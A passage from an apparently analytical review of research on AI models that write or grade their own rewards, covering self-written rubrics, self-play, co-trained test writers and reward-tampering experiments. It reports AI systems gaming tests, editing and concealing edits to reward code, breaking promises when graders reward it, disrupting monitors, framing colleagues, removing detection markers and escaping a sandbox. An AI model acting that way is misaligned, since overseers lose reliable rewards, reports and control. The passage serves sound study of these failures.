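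The panel's judgements without a rubric are only the opinions of three language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once. The policy had no part in writing the rubric, so the experiment involved no conflict of interest over it. A rule can be lenient simply because its author forgot to penalise something. To show that a stake in the reward makes rubrics worse, an experiment has to let the policy write them and compare the result with training on rubrics written by someone else.

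### Writing a rubric and then answering to it

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, ran such a comparison. Their policy reads a request, writes a rubric for it and then writes an answer. A separate frozen judge, which they trained for the purpose, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Some criteria are hard rules, such as a word limit, and others are principles, such as being concise. Hard rules count double, so the score of answer y on rubric r is

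S(y, r) = (2 × hard rules met + principles met) / (2 × all hard rules + all principles)

The reward combines three parts:

R = 0.3 S(y, r*) + 0.5 S(y, r̂) + 0.2 F

Here r* is a reference rubric from an existing dataset, r̂ is the rubric the policy wrote, and F is a reward for format. The policy is trained on the tokens of its rubric as well as those of its answer. It could therefore learn to collude with itself by writing easy rubrics, just as a model whose grades are trained could learn to give itself high grades.

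Yu and colleagues foresaw that the policy might write a few trivial criteria, and they designed the format reward to prevent it. If n is the number of criteria in the policy's rubric,

F = max(0, 1 − |n − 10|/5)

A rubric with ten criteria earns 1, one with eight earns 0.6, and one with five or fewer, or 15 or more, earns nothing. An output also earns nothing if a program can't find both the rubric and the answer in it. The researchers chose ten because it was the most common number of criteria in the reference rubrics.

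This discourages short rubrics but not easy ones. Suppose the policy writes ten demanding criteria and its answer scores 0.6 on them. It earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5 from its own rubric and the format. With ten trivial criteria, such as "must be in English" and "must address the request", it would earn 0.7. The reference rubric, which has a weight of 0.3, offsets this gain only if the answer gets worse. The answer's score on the reference rubric would have to fall by more than 0.67, say from 0.9 to 0.2, to outweigh the gain from the trivial rubric. The researchers also trained on the policy's own rubrics alone, which removed this penalty for worse answers.

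The researchers taught Qwen3-8B-Base the format with 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. They tested the resulting models' answers on three instruction-following benchmarks. To test the rubrics, they had a Qwen3-8B judge use the rubrics to pick the best answers in RewardBench 2, a test for judges.

| Source of the rubric reward | Instruction following | Judge's accuracy with the model's rubrics |
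|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Reference rubrics only | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Own rubrics only | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63 |

The model trained on its own rubrics followed instructions about as well as the one trained on reference rubrics. Its overall lead of 0.36 points is too small to mean much, and it was slightly behind on two of the three benchmarks. A model half the size did better with its own rubrics, averaging 43.21 on two benchmarks, against 39.55 with reference rubrics. These benchmarks were outside the training loop, so the policy can't just have learned to write empty rubrics and ignore the request.

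But the model's rubrics did become worse guides for judging. After reinforcement learning, they scored 3.6 points lower than before it, and lower than the original model's rubrics before it had learned the format (71.26). Accuracy fell by seven or eight points on each of factual correctness, focus and safety, but rose by about four on mathematics. Training on reference rubrics improved the model's rubrics, even though no part of that reward scored them directly.

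Yu and colleagues suggest that the self-trained rubrics turned into "internal control cues" for the model's own writing. This is plausible, because a model that tends to miss word limits can benefit from writing the limit down. But that reminder may not help a judge compare two answers that both meet the limit. A drift towards easy criteria would also explain the fall, because a criterion that every answer meets can't help a judge choose between them.

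The other measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. The score of the model's answers on its own rubrics rose from 58.91 to 69.00 on one benchmark and from 60.15 to 75.45 on another, but either better answers or easier rubrics would raise these scores. In the run that used only reference rubrics, the scores rose almost as much, to 68.70 and 75.12, even though the policy got no reward for writing easy rubrics. This is some evidence against a large shift towards easy criteria, but similar scores could have different causes in the two runs. A better test would be to score the same answers against rubrics written before and after training. If the answers met more of the later criteria, the rubrics would have become easier.

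The run was also short. The results were best at around step 90 of 120, after the policy had written about 23,000 outputs. Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging model improved greatly at first and collapsed only in a much longer run. Ninety steps are too few to tell whether the rubrics would keep getting worse, or whether the answers would eventually get worse with them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* lists feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating a rubric and a policy together. The self-trained rubrics might be an early sign of such drift, or they might have specialised harmlessly and then stopped changing.

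### Generated rubrics under mild pressure

Some evidence also suggests that model-written rubrics are reasonably hard to exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* includes 169 questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, including one about ivermectin. Each has a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim. Eleven models wrote rubrics without any hint that the questions were unanswerable. An attacking model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible. On 150 of the questions, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one under 8% of the best model's rubrics and 26% of the worst model's.

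These percentages depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one author's rubrics on 45 hard questions, Qin and colleagues kept the attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that compared answers with the certificate. With one checker, 33% of attacks succeeded; with another, 76% did. On the hard questions, no attack succeeded against a rubric made directly from the certificate. That suggests better rubrics were possible, although the checker used the same certificate and so wasn't fully independent of the rubric.

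The researchers also ran a milder test without an attacker, because few ordinary policies try to exploit a rubric. A Claude Opus model wrote one rubric for each of 18 hard questions. A Claude Sonnet model, which never saw the rubric, wrote five answers to each question, and a judge scored them against it. The top-scoring answer was honest for 13 questions. For the other five, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have led to an honest choice. The top-scoring answer was dishonest for 27.8% of the questions, compared with 44.4% for an answer chosen at random.

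A generated rubric can help select honest answers, even on questions chosen for their difficulty. There were no failures in the 13 cases, but a true failure rate of 20% would still produce that result about one time in 18. The researchers also used the rubric only to pick the best of five answers, not to train a model. A dishonest answer could be picked only if it appeared among five ordinary attempts, whereas training can make a rare kind of answer common. And because the Opus model had no stake in the scores, the result covers only the honest mistakes of a disinterested rubric writer. Those mistakes seem to do little damage when the rubric is used only to choose among a few answers.

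The attacks are a reason to worry about heavier optimization pressure. On the hard questions, the attacker beat the rubrics of seven of the eleven rubric authors at least as often as it beat a crude generic rubric asking for decisive answers. Qin and colleagues think an attacker may be able to learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. The policy in *Think-with-Rubrics* always has its own rubric in context when it answers, which helps it follow good criteria but would also help it exploit bad ones.

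Asking the models to write rubrics that reward faithful handling of the evidence helped only in part. Successful attacks on the hard questions fell from 36% to 22% for one model's rubrics, from 42% to 36% for another's and from 67% to 49% for a third's. Only the third drop was clearly larger than chance would produce, and it would be less clear after correcting for the three comparisons.

### Setting tasks and solving them

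A model can also choose the questions it is trained on, instead of writing the criteria. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a form of self-play, which is training in which a model learns by playing against or working with itself. The same model proposes a task as the setter, then attempts it as the solver. The training uses no problems written by people. Software that can run programs, called the environment, checks that the task is valid and produces the correct answer.

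*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the tasks as coding problems for deductive, abductive and inductive reasoning. In a deductive task, for example, the setter might supply a program and an input, and the solver would have to predict the output. The environment finds the right answer by running the program, so the setter can't make a false answer count as correct. No judge reads the solver's explanation, so persuasive writing can't help the solver.

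The setter still controls how hard the tasks are. A setter rewarded whenever the solver succeeded could ask for the sum of 1 and 1 every time, while one rewarded whenever the solver failed could set tasks that no one could solve. Both extremes are useless for training, because attempts that all get the same score have an advantage of zero. Absolute Zero instead rewards the setter for tasks that are "both challenging and learnable".

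Several reward rules implement this idea. Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. One simple rule gives the setter a reward of 1 − p if some attempts succeed and some fail, and zero otherwise. Another gives 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Setter earns 1 − p on mixed results | Setter earns 1 − 2\|p − ½\| |
|---|---|---|
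| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither rule distinguishes a hard problem from one that can only be solved by guessing. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of eight outputs it will produce. About one attempt in eight succeeds by luck, so the setter earns 0.875 under the first rule, though the solver has learned nothing useful. Under the second rule, the setter earns more if there are only two possible outputs. Both tasks are valid and have correct answers, so the environment would not reject them.

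The problem is worse where no environment can supply the answer. A developer might treat the solver's most common answer as correct and reward the setter for questions on which the solver's answers disagree. But answers also disagree when a question is ambiguous or has no answer, and as the setter's questions get harder, the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. One response is to use only subjects in which a program can check the result. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, point to PSV, a 2026 self-play method that relies on a formal verifier, which is software that checks a proof that a program meets its specification.

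### Training code writers and test writers together

Programming allows a form of grading that falls between checking against an independent answer and applying a rule the model wrote itself. A test consists of an input and the output a program should produce from it. Existing datasets often have only a few tests for each problem, so a wrong program may pass them all. Researchers have therefore trained models to write more tests while learning to write programs.

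*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a model only for writing tests that correct programs pass encourages "trivial or overly permissive tests", because a test that accepts everything never rejects a correct program. In the paper's method, the reward also depends on how a test handles wrong programs. A test that rejects even one correct program gets a negative reward, and the penalty grows with the number of wrong programs it accepts.

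Nunez and Najafirad also use one model to write both programs and tests, producing 16 programs and 32 tests for each problem. A program's reward is the share of the dataset's own tests that it passes. A test's reward is the mutual information between its results and the programs' rewards, which measures how much one learns about those rewards from seeing which programs pass the test. The test's reward is zero if better programs tend to fail it or if passing is unrelated to quality.

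For example, suppose programs A and B pass all the dataset's tests, while C and D pass only 40% of them.

| Programs that pass the new test | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0 bits | 0 |
| A and C | 0 bits | 0 |
| A and B | 1 bit | 1 |
| C and D | 1 bit | 0, because the worse programs pass |

With this reward, a seven-billion-parameter model solved an average of 35.94% of problems across five benchmarks, up from 30.18% before training. When the researchers instead rewarded any test that all the correct programs passed, the model solved 33.91%. When it was trained without writing tests, it solved 33.51%. The easily gamed reward therefore removed most of the benefit of learning to write tests, but left the model no worse at programming than if it had never written any. The 0.40-point difference between the last two results is smaller than the 0.61-point difference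 between two independent runs of the full method.

These figures measure the programs, so they don't directly show that the tests became trivial. They also come from a set-up in which trivial tests could do little harm. The reward for the model's programs comes from the dataset's tests, so a bad program gains nothing when the model writes an easy test.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, did let model-written tests determine the reward for programs, but gave the two jobs to separate models. The code writer earns more by passing tests, including old ones that earlier programs failed. The test writer earns

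R_test = 0.5 V + 0.5 D

where V is the share of its tests that are valid and D measures their difficulty. Before there is any record of failed tests, D is 1 − P, where P is the share of the new tests that the program passes. Later, D compares the new tests with the old ones.

Wang and colleagues run every test against a known correct solution so that the test writer can't win by writing tests that no correct solution could pass. They discard tests that crash or repeat an earlier one. If a test states the wrong output, they correct the output but don't count the test as valid.

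They also varied the balance between validity and difficulty in the test writer's reward. When that reward depended only on validity, the test writer in their smallest pair of models settled on trivial tests, and the code writer's rewards became inflated. When it depended only on difficulty, training became unstable, and a combined score for the tests' accuracy and ability to expose faults was 3.94, compared with 7.14 for equal weights. The drift to trivial tests is an example of a lenient rule without a conflict of interest. The test writer was a different model from the code writer and gained nothing when the programs passed. It wrote easy tests because those were the most likely to be valid.

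Wang and colleagues argue that a single model doing both jobs would also collude with itself if it could see the program while writing the tests. Their payoffs show how. If all the tests are valid, the test writer earns 0.5 + 0.5(1 − P) and the code writer earns P. One model collecting both rewards would get

0.5 + 0.5(1 − P) + P = 1 + 0.5P

so it would do best by making its tests so easy that the program passed them all. This only affects training if the update credits the test's tokens with the combined reward. If each role is credited only with its own reward, as in Nunez and Najafirad's method, the test writer still gains by making P smaller. The same model can therefore have a strong incentive to collude or none at all, depending on how the developer assigns the credit.

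The *Code-A1* experiments don't show whether such collusion happens, because the researchers hid the program from the test writer in the single-model version as a precaution. With 1.5 billion parameters, the separate models averaged 56.95% on three programming benchmarks and the single model averaged 55.88%. With seven billion, the scores were closer, at 70.72% and 70.39%. When the researchers hid the program from the separate test writer too, the smaller pair scored 55.00%, slightly below the single model. Separation seems to help because it lets the test writer read the program, which the researchers didn't consider safe with one model.

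Combining the roles has advantages, which helps explain why developers keep doing it. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) compares training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and tests jointly with training it on each task separately. The model's score on TACO, a collection of programming problems, rose from 5.63 to 11.16 with training on programs alone and to 7.85 with training on tests alone, so learning to write tests helped somewhat with writing programs. Joint training improved both skills. But imposing the stricter of two test rewards from the start made learning sparse and unstable, much as the difficulty-only reward did in *Code-A1*.

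All these methods for programs and tests rely on some ground truth, either a correct solution or a set of trusted tests. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without ground truth to future work, and warn that the model could then produce "coordinated hallucinations" when it writes both the programs and the tests. For instance, if it misread "from 1 to 10" as leaving out 10, its tests would contain the same mistake as its programs, so those programs would pass and correct ones would fail. A reward for telling good programs from bad would then strengthen the misreading.

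## Experiments on the step from gaming a reward to editing it

The models discussed so far graded answers or wrote rubrics because researchers asked them to. A model that can edit files might also change a reward that nobody asked it to touch. An optimal agent would do this whenever that increased its reward, but a trained model first has to learn the behaviour. One worry is that a model rewarded for milder cheating, such as gaming its score, will go on to edit the code that produces the score. Researchers have been testing this since 2024 and have found that editing sometimes follows, but they disagree about how far the cheating spreads.

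### From flattery to the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises the first such experiment, by Denison and colleagues at the company. They trained a model in a series of environments that it could game, each allowing more serious cheating than the last. The model earned reward in the first by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to what appeared to be its own reward code. They never trained it in this environment, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier stages.

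The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also concealed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never edited the code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so in about 137, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model not to flatter users made it tamper much less often, but still more often than the comparison model. Adding a reward for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to the original training made no significant difference.

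The rate of about one in 730 comes from trials that had no effect on the model's weights. In a real training run, the updates would reinforce any edit that raised the reward, so even a rare behaviour could become more common if the run included enough attempts.

### Whether the test invited the behaviour

Critics objected that the last environment was confusing enough to provoke edits by itself. The user asked how many training episodes the model had completed, but the files didn't contain that information. The reward code returned −10 whatever the model did, and a second file checked that nobody had changed it. The model had also read that its reward came from a preference model, which this code didn't use. A reasonable reader might conclude that the code was broken or that the task was a trick question.

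Some transcripts support this objection. In several, the model seemed confused, or gave a harmless reason for its edit and told the user about it. The count of 45 includes both these cases and others in which the model planned to raise its reward without getting caught.

The researchers replied that the user had asked only for a number, so rewriting the reward code was objectionable whatever the reason. They agreed that they should have described the mixture of motives and that a more realistic test would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, since the researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models would behave in everyday use.

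The objection seems right about what the count measures, but it doesn't explain the contrast between the two models. Even if only a quarter of the edits were real attempts to gain reward, the rate would be about 34 in 100,000, versus zero for the comparison model.

A stronger objection is that the model may have learned a general habit of editing files rather than a tendency to seek reward, since the earlier stages rewarded it for altering a checklist. The retraining result is some evidence against this, because training the model not to flatter users also reduced the tampering, even though flattery doesn't involve editing files.

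### Trying again after a low score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, asked whether a model could discover the same cheats without any training on them. They tested four OpenAI models already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Each model had several attempts at a task within one conversation. When an attempt scored too low, the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

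Letting models try repeatedly within a conversation uncovered cheating that single attempts almost never did. In one task from Anthropic's series, a model could succeed only by editing a checklist to claim research it hadn't done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of conversations with repeated attempts. For the other three models, the share rose from just above zero in single attempts to as high as 97% in conversations with repeated attempts.

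Reflection alone never led a model to edit its reward code. Models did so only after the researchers also changed their weights. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini make up to five attempts at each of the earlier tasks, trained it on the successful ones, and then gave it a single attempt at a task where it could edit the reward code. In two of three runs, the resulting model tampered with the code, though very rarely. Models trained on successes from single attempts never did.

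The difference may come from how much cheating each model practised. Two of the three runs with single attempts ended early because they produced too few successes to train on, so those models never reached the later tasks. The tasks could not be passed honestly, so every success was a cheat. In ordinary training, honest successes would usually make up most of the examples. McKee-Reid and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about ordinary training from such small experiments.

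### Cheating on realistic coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment with coding environments from the company's own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the method at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). MacDiarmid's team first taught the model some ways to cheat the tests, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to programming tests.

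According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of just answering. The article lists three remedies: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated the blatant misbehaviour. This result makes more sense if the harm comes from a model learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules than if cheating is harmful in itself.

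Golechha and colleagues reproduced the same effect, less consistently, in four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most settings. When only the synthetic documents described the cheats, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

One evaluation tests whether a model will disrupt a monitor, and another tests whether it will frame a colleague. The Olmo models that had learned to cheat from the documents disrupted the monitor in 4–15% of tests and framed the colleague in 15–65%. Disrupting a monitor is closer to editing a reward, since both interfere with oversight, but framing the colleague accounted for most of the rise in overall misbehaviour.

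It is also unclear how much of the misbehaviour came from cheating. The synthetic documents alone made two of the four models misbehave significantly more before reinforcement learning began, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. One control model also came to misbehave slightly more, even though the cheats didn't work in its training environment. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest model learned to cheat, but its overall misbehaviour fell.

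### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing that belief and observing whether the model's behaviour changed too. Reward-seeking is different from cheating, since a model can cheat without considering its grader, for instance by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

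They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents that described a grader rewarding comprehensions and users preferring loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap is

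R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it follows the users' preference. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model with information about only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The model could then write comprehensions to satisfy users and be mistaken for a reward-seeker.

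The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to stated preferences in general.

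In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
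| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who tested only the version with this belief would see a model that nearly always kept its promises, and might not realise that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

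Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose training they knew more about. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 33 to 86 points after Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it to cheat on tests. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, that Redwood trained in the same way. That model's gap changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

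These findings are relevant to Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal, because the o3 checkpoints, unlike his robot, reasoned about graders and became more inclined to follow them. But the experiment doesn't show whether they valued the grader's approval for its own sake. A model might also follow the grader because it treats it as the best evidence of what its developers really want, much as an employee pays more attention to what earns a bonus than to the company's mission statement.

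A model can also side with a grader without editing it. In some evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts. A model that reads the scoring code can tailor its answer to that code without changing it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the reward process, but they mainly measured whose preferences a model follows.

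### A reward hacker that behaves normally elsewhere

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to cheat on a much larger scale. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, in many production environments that were vulnerable to cheating. The team considered this a plausible proxy for a real training run in which the company had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

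In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. The researchers also found it "willing to tamper with its own reward function". This is the most direct recent evidence that learning to cheat can lead a large model to edit its reward, but it doesn't show how often the model would tamper if nobody had arranged the opportunity.

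Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the study, reports that the model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This helps explain Tangermann's more alarming report that the model gave advice on building bioweapons and planning a ransomware attack.

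This fits with Højmark and colleagues' findings, since in both studies a model's conduct depended on its beliefs about grading. It fits less well with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that cheating spread to unrelated evaluations. Part of the conflict may come from which evaluations counted as unrelated, since a model might take an agentic evaluation for another graded exercise even if nobody mentions a grade. That would also explain why safety training on conversations failed to carry over to agentic tasks.

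Another possible explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the hacking Opus treated cheating as an acceptable part of training and so had no reason to see itself as malicious. In an earlier experiment, models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious, but not when the user requested the code for a cybersecurity class. Inoculation prompting appears to work in a similar way, by changing what the cheating means.

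The blog also describes a proposal by the writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, carries over from training to ordinary use even when it serves no purpose there. A long plan to break into a system has to be worked out from the situation, so a model would pursue it only where it helped. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguished between types of grader. A model can hack an automated test, but it can only flatter or otherwise game a grader that applies a rubric, and it may correctly treat human users as more like the rubric grader. If so, training on rubric scores would mainly teach subtle persuasion, which resembles what happened in Zhou's experiments. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and the studies also differ in their models, training and evaluations.

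The normal behaviour is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model's prediction of whether a grader is present. These predictions are sometimes wrong, as Højmark and colleagues point out. An agent that misclassified a real company's network as a benchmark might behave as it would in a benchmark.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

Some systems improve by editing themselves, using scores to help choose which versions to develop further. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a language model plus the code for its tools and workflow. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants, and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent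 solved 50% of the problems on one benchmark, up from 20% for the first agent.

The researchers also used the system on a different fault. The language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call instead of calling the tool, and might report that tests had passed when it hadn't run them. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really called a tool. If the model copied those markers into its own text, a checking program caught it and lowered the agent's score.

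One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. It left the fault itself unfixed. Another agent scored 1.67 by honest means, so choosing between them by score alone would have favored the agent that still had the fault.

The agents couldn't see the checking program in this experiment, and the successful cheat didn't alter it. But removing the markers was still tampering, because they were an input to the score. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see how the checking program worked. Hiding the program therefore reduced cheating, but it couldn't protect a part of the measurement that ran inside the agent's own code.

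The conflict of interest here lies with the agent, not the language model inside it. The model's weights stayed fixed, so its tendency to cheat didn't increase. But a high-scoring version of the agent was more likely to become a parent, and its descendants could then inherit the altered code.

The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other self-improving systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable. This doesn't automatically give an agent access to its evaluator, but the developer then has to protect the evaluator separately.

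### Reading the answers and blanking the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is an engineer's account of months spent running automatic loops that rewrite prompts, mostly for contract review, to raise a score. In early runs, the agents could open files from previous evaluations, some of which contained the expected answers, and they scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. The same instructions scored 68.1% (32 cases) in a sandbox without access to tools or old files.

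Across six sets of cases, runs that used the leftover answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The agents had also passed one contract case with a faulty answer key, which helped expose the problem because no honest reading would produce the key's answer.

Wahi reports results from single runs, but repeating an unchanged test usually changed the score by at most one case, so a gap of 15 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents read the evaluator's answers without editing anything, so this is reward hacking but not tampering.

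The case closest to tampering came from another loop, in which one model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever instructions brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, and the evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder.

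For example, suppose the reference ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. Its average error is 1.25. Rating every program 3 would give an average error of only 0.5, even though identical ratings don't separate good programs from bad ones.

The rewriting model had permission to change the rubric, and a selection rule that rewarded this edit caused the damage. The edit didn't require any intent to raise the score. Self-grading can become more lenient in the same way. A person found the error by checking the result, which nobody would have done based on the score alone.

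### What changes when the model sets the reward

In most of these experiments, the model had access to a reward that it hadn't written. To tamper with the reward, the model had to find an opportunity and take it, which happened about once in 730 trials in Anthropic's first experiment. A model that grades itself doesn't need to find an opportunity, because it writes its own reward on every attempt. The low rates of tampering in these studies are therefore no reason to expect grade inflation to be rare.

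Asking a model to score its own answer also always signals that the answer is being graded. Qi and colleagues' model behaved normally when there was no such signal. It isn't known whether a model like theirs would inflate its own score when asked for one, or would do so only if the score affected its training.

Conversely, self-grading might make a model more likely to tamper. The nearest thing to evidence for this is the altered checklist in Anthropic's experiment, because the model was in effect reporting on its own work, and the report determined its reward. Models that went through that stage later edited reward code on rare occasions, but they had also been through the other stages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false self-reports from that of flattery.

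A more direct test could give Africa and Ting's Selfgrade and Honest models an unrelated task in a workspace where they could also edit the score, and compare how often each model did so. At a rate of one edit per 730 trials, a researcher would need about 2,200 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one edit, and many more to compare the two models reliably.

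## What has been observed in AI companies' own training

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their current models to help build the next ones. But the figures they publish don't show how often a model writes or applies the reward used to train its successor, and almost all public information about this comes from the companies.

### How much of the work models do

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures are self-reported and appear in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

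Anthropic's figure is a share of the code produced, while OpenAI's is the growth in a share of computing power. OpenAI's share grew a hundredfold, so it can't have started above 1% of computing power, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of it.

Neither figure is specific to rewards. If 1% of a company's code computes rewards, Claude could write 80% of all the code and still have written all or none of that 1%. The amount of code is also a poor guide to influence, because a ten-line grader may determine the reward for thousands of attempts. And whoever writes the code may not have chosen the rule. An engineer who tells Claude exactly which answers should pass has done most of the work of designing the reward, even if Claude writes the code.

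Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi (2026), gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. These scores don't measure the share of research each model does. In the August 2026 risk report that the post covers, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to an article on Webull, with less confidence than in previous reports.

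Models also help to build training environments, which contain the tasks and the rules for scoring them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models increasingly taking over this work, but doesn't give the proportion they do. The clearest public examples of models supplying rewards in production are still Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, whose developers use each model to judge its own answers.

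### Faulty rewards in production

ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese account of a company post from 31 August, reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments in use had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

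These faults can have very different effects. The policy learns nothing from a task so broken that every attempt scores 0, but it learns to use a trick that earns full marks. The figure also counts environments rather than training time, and a company may use some environments far more than others.

ITmedia doesn't report whether people or AI introduced the faults. The figure is good evidence that production rewards are often wrong, but because people write faulty tests too, it isn't evidence that a conflict of interest caused the errors.

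Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had hacked the reward or could have. The resulting model was the deliberately misaligned Claude that tampered with its own reward function in simulations. According to ITmedia, neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously, so the hackable environments were probably the cause. But Anthropic had selected these environments for the purpose, and an ordinary training run would mix them with many sound ones, which might weaken the effect.

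### What Anthropic told investors

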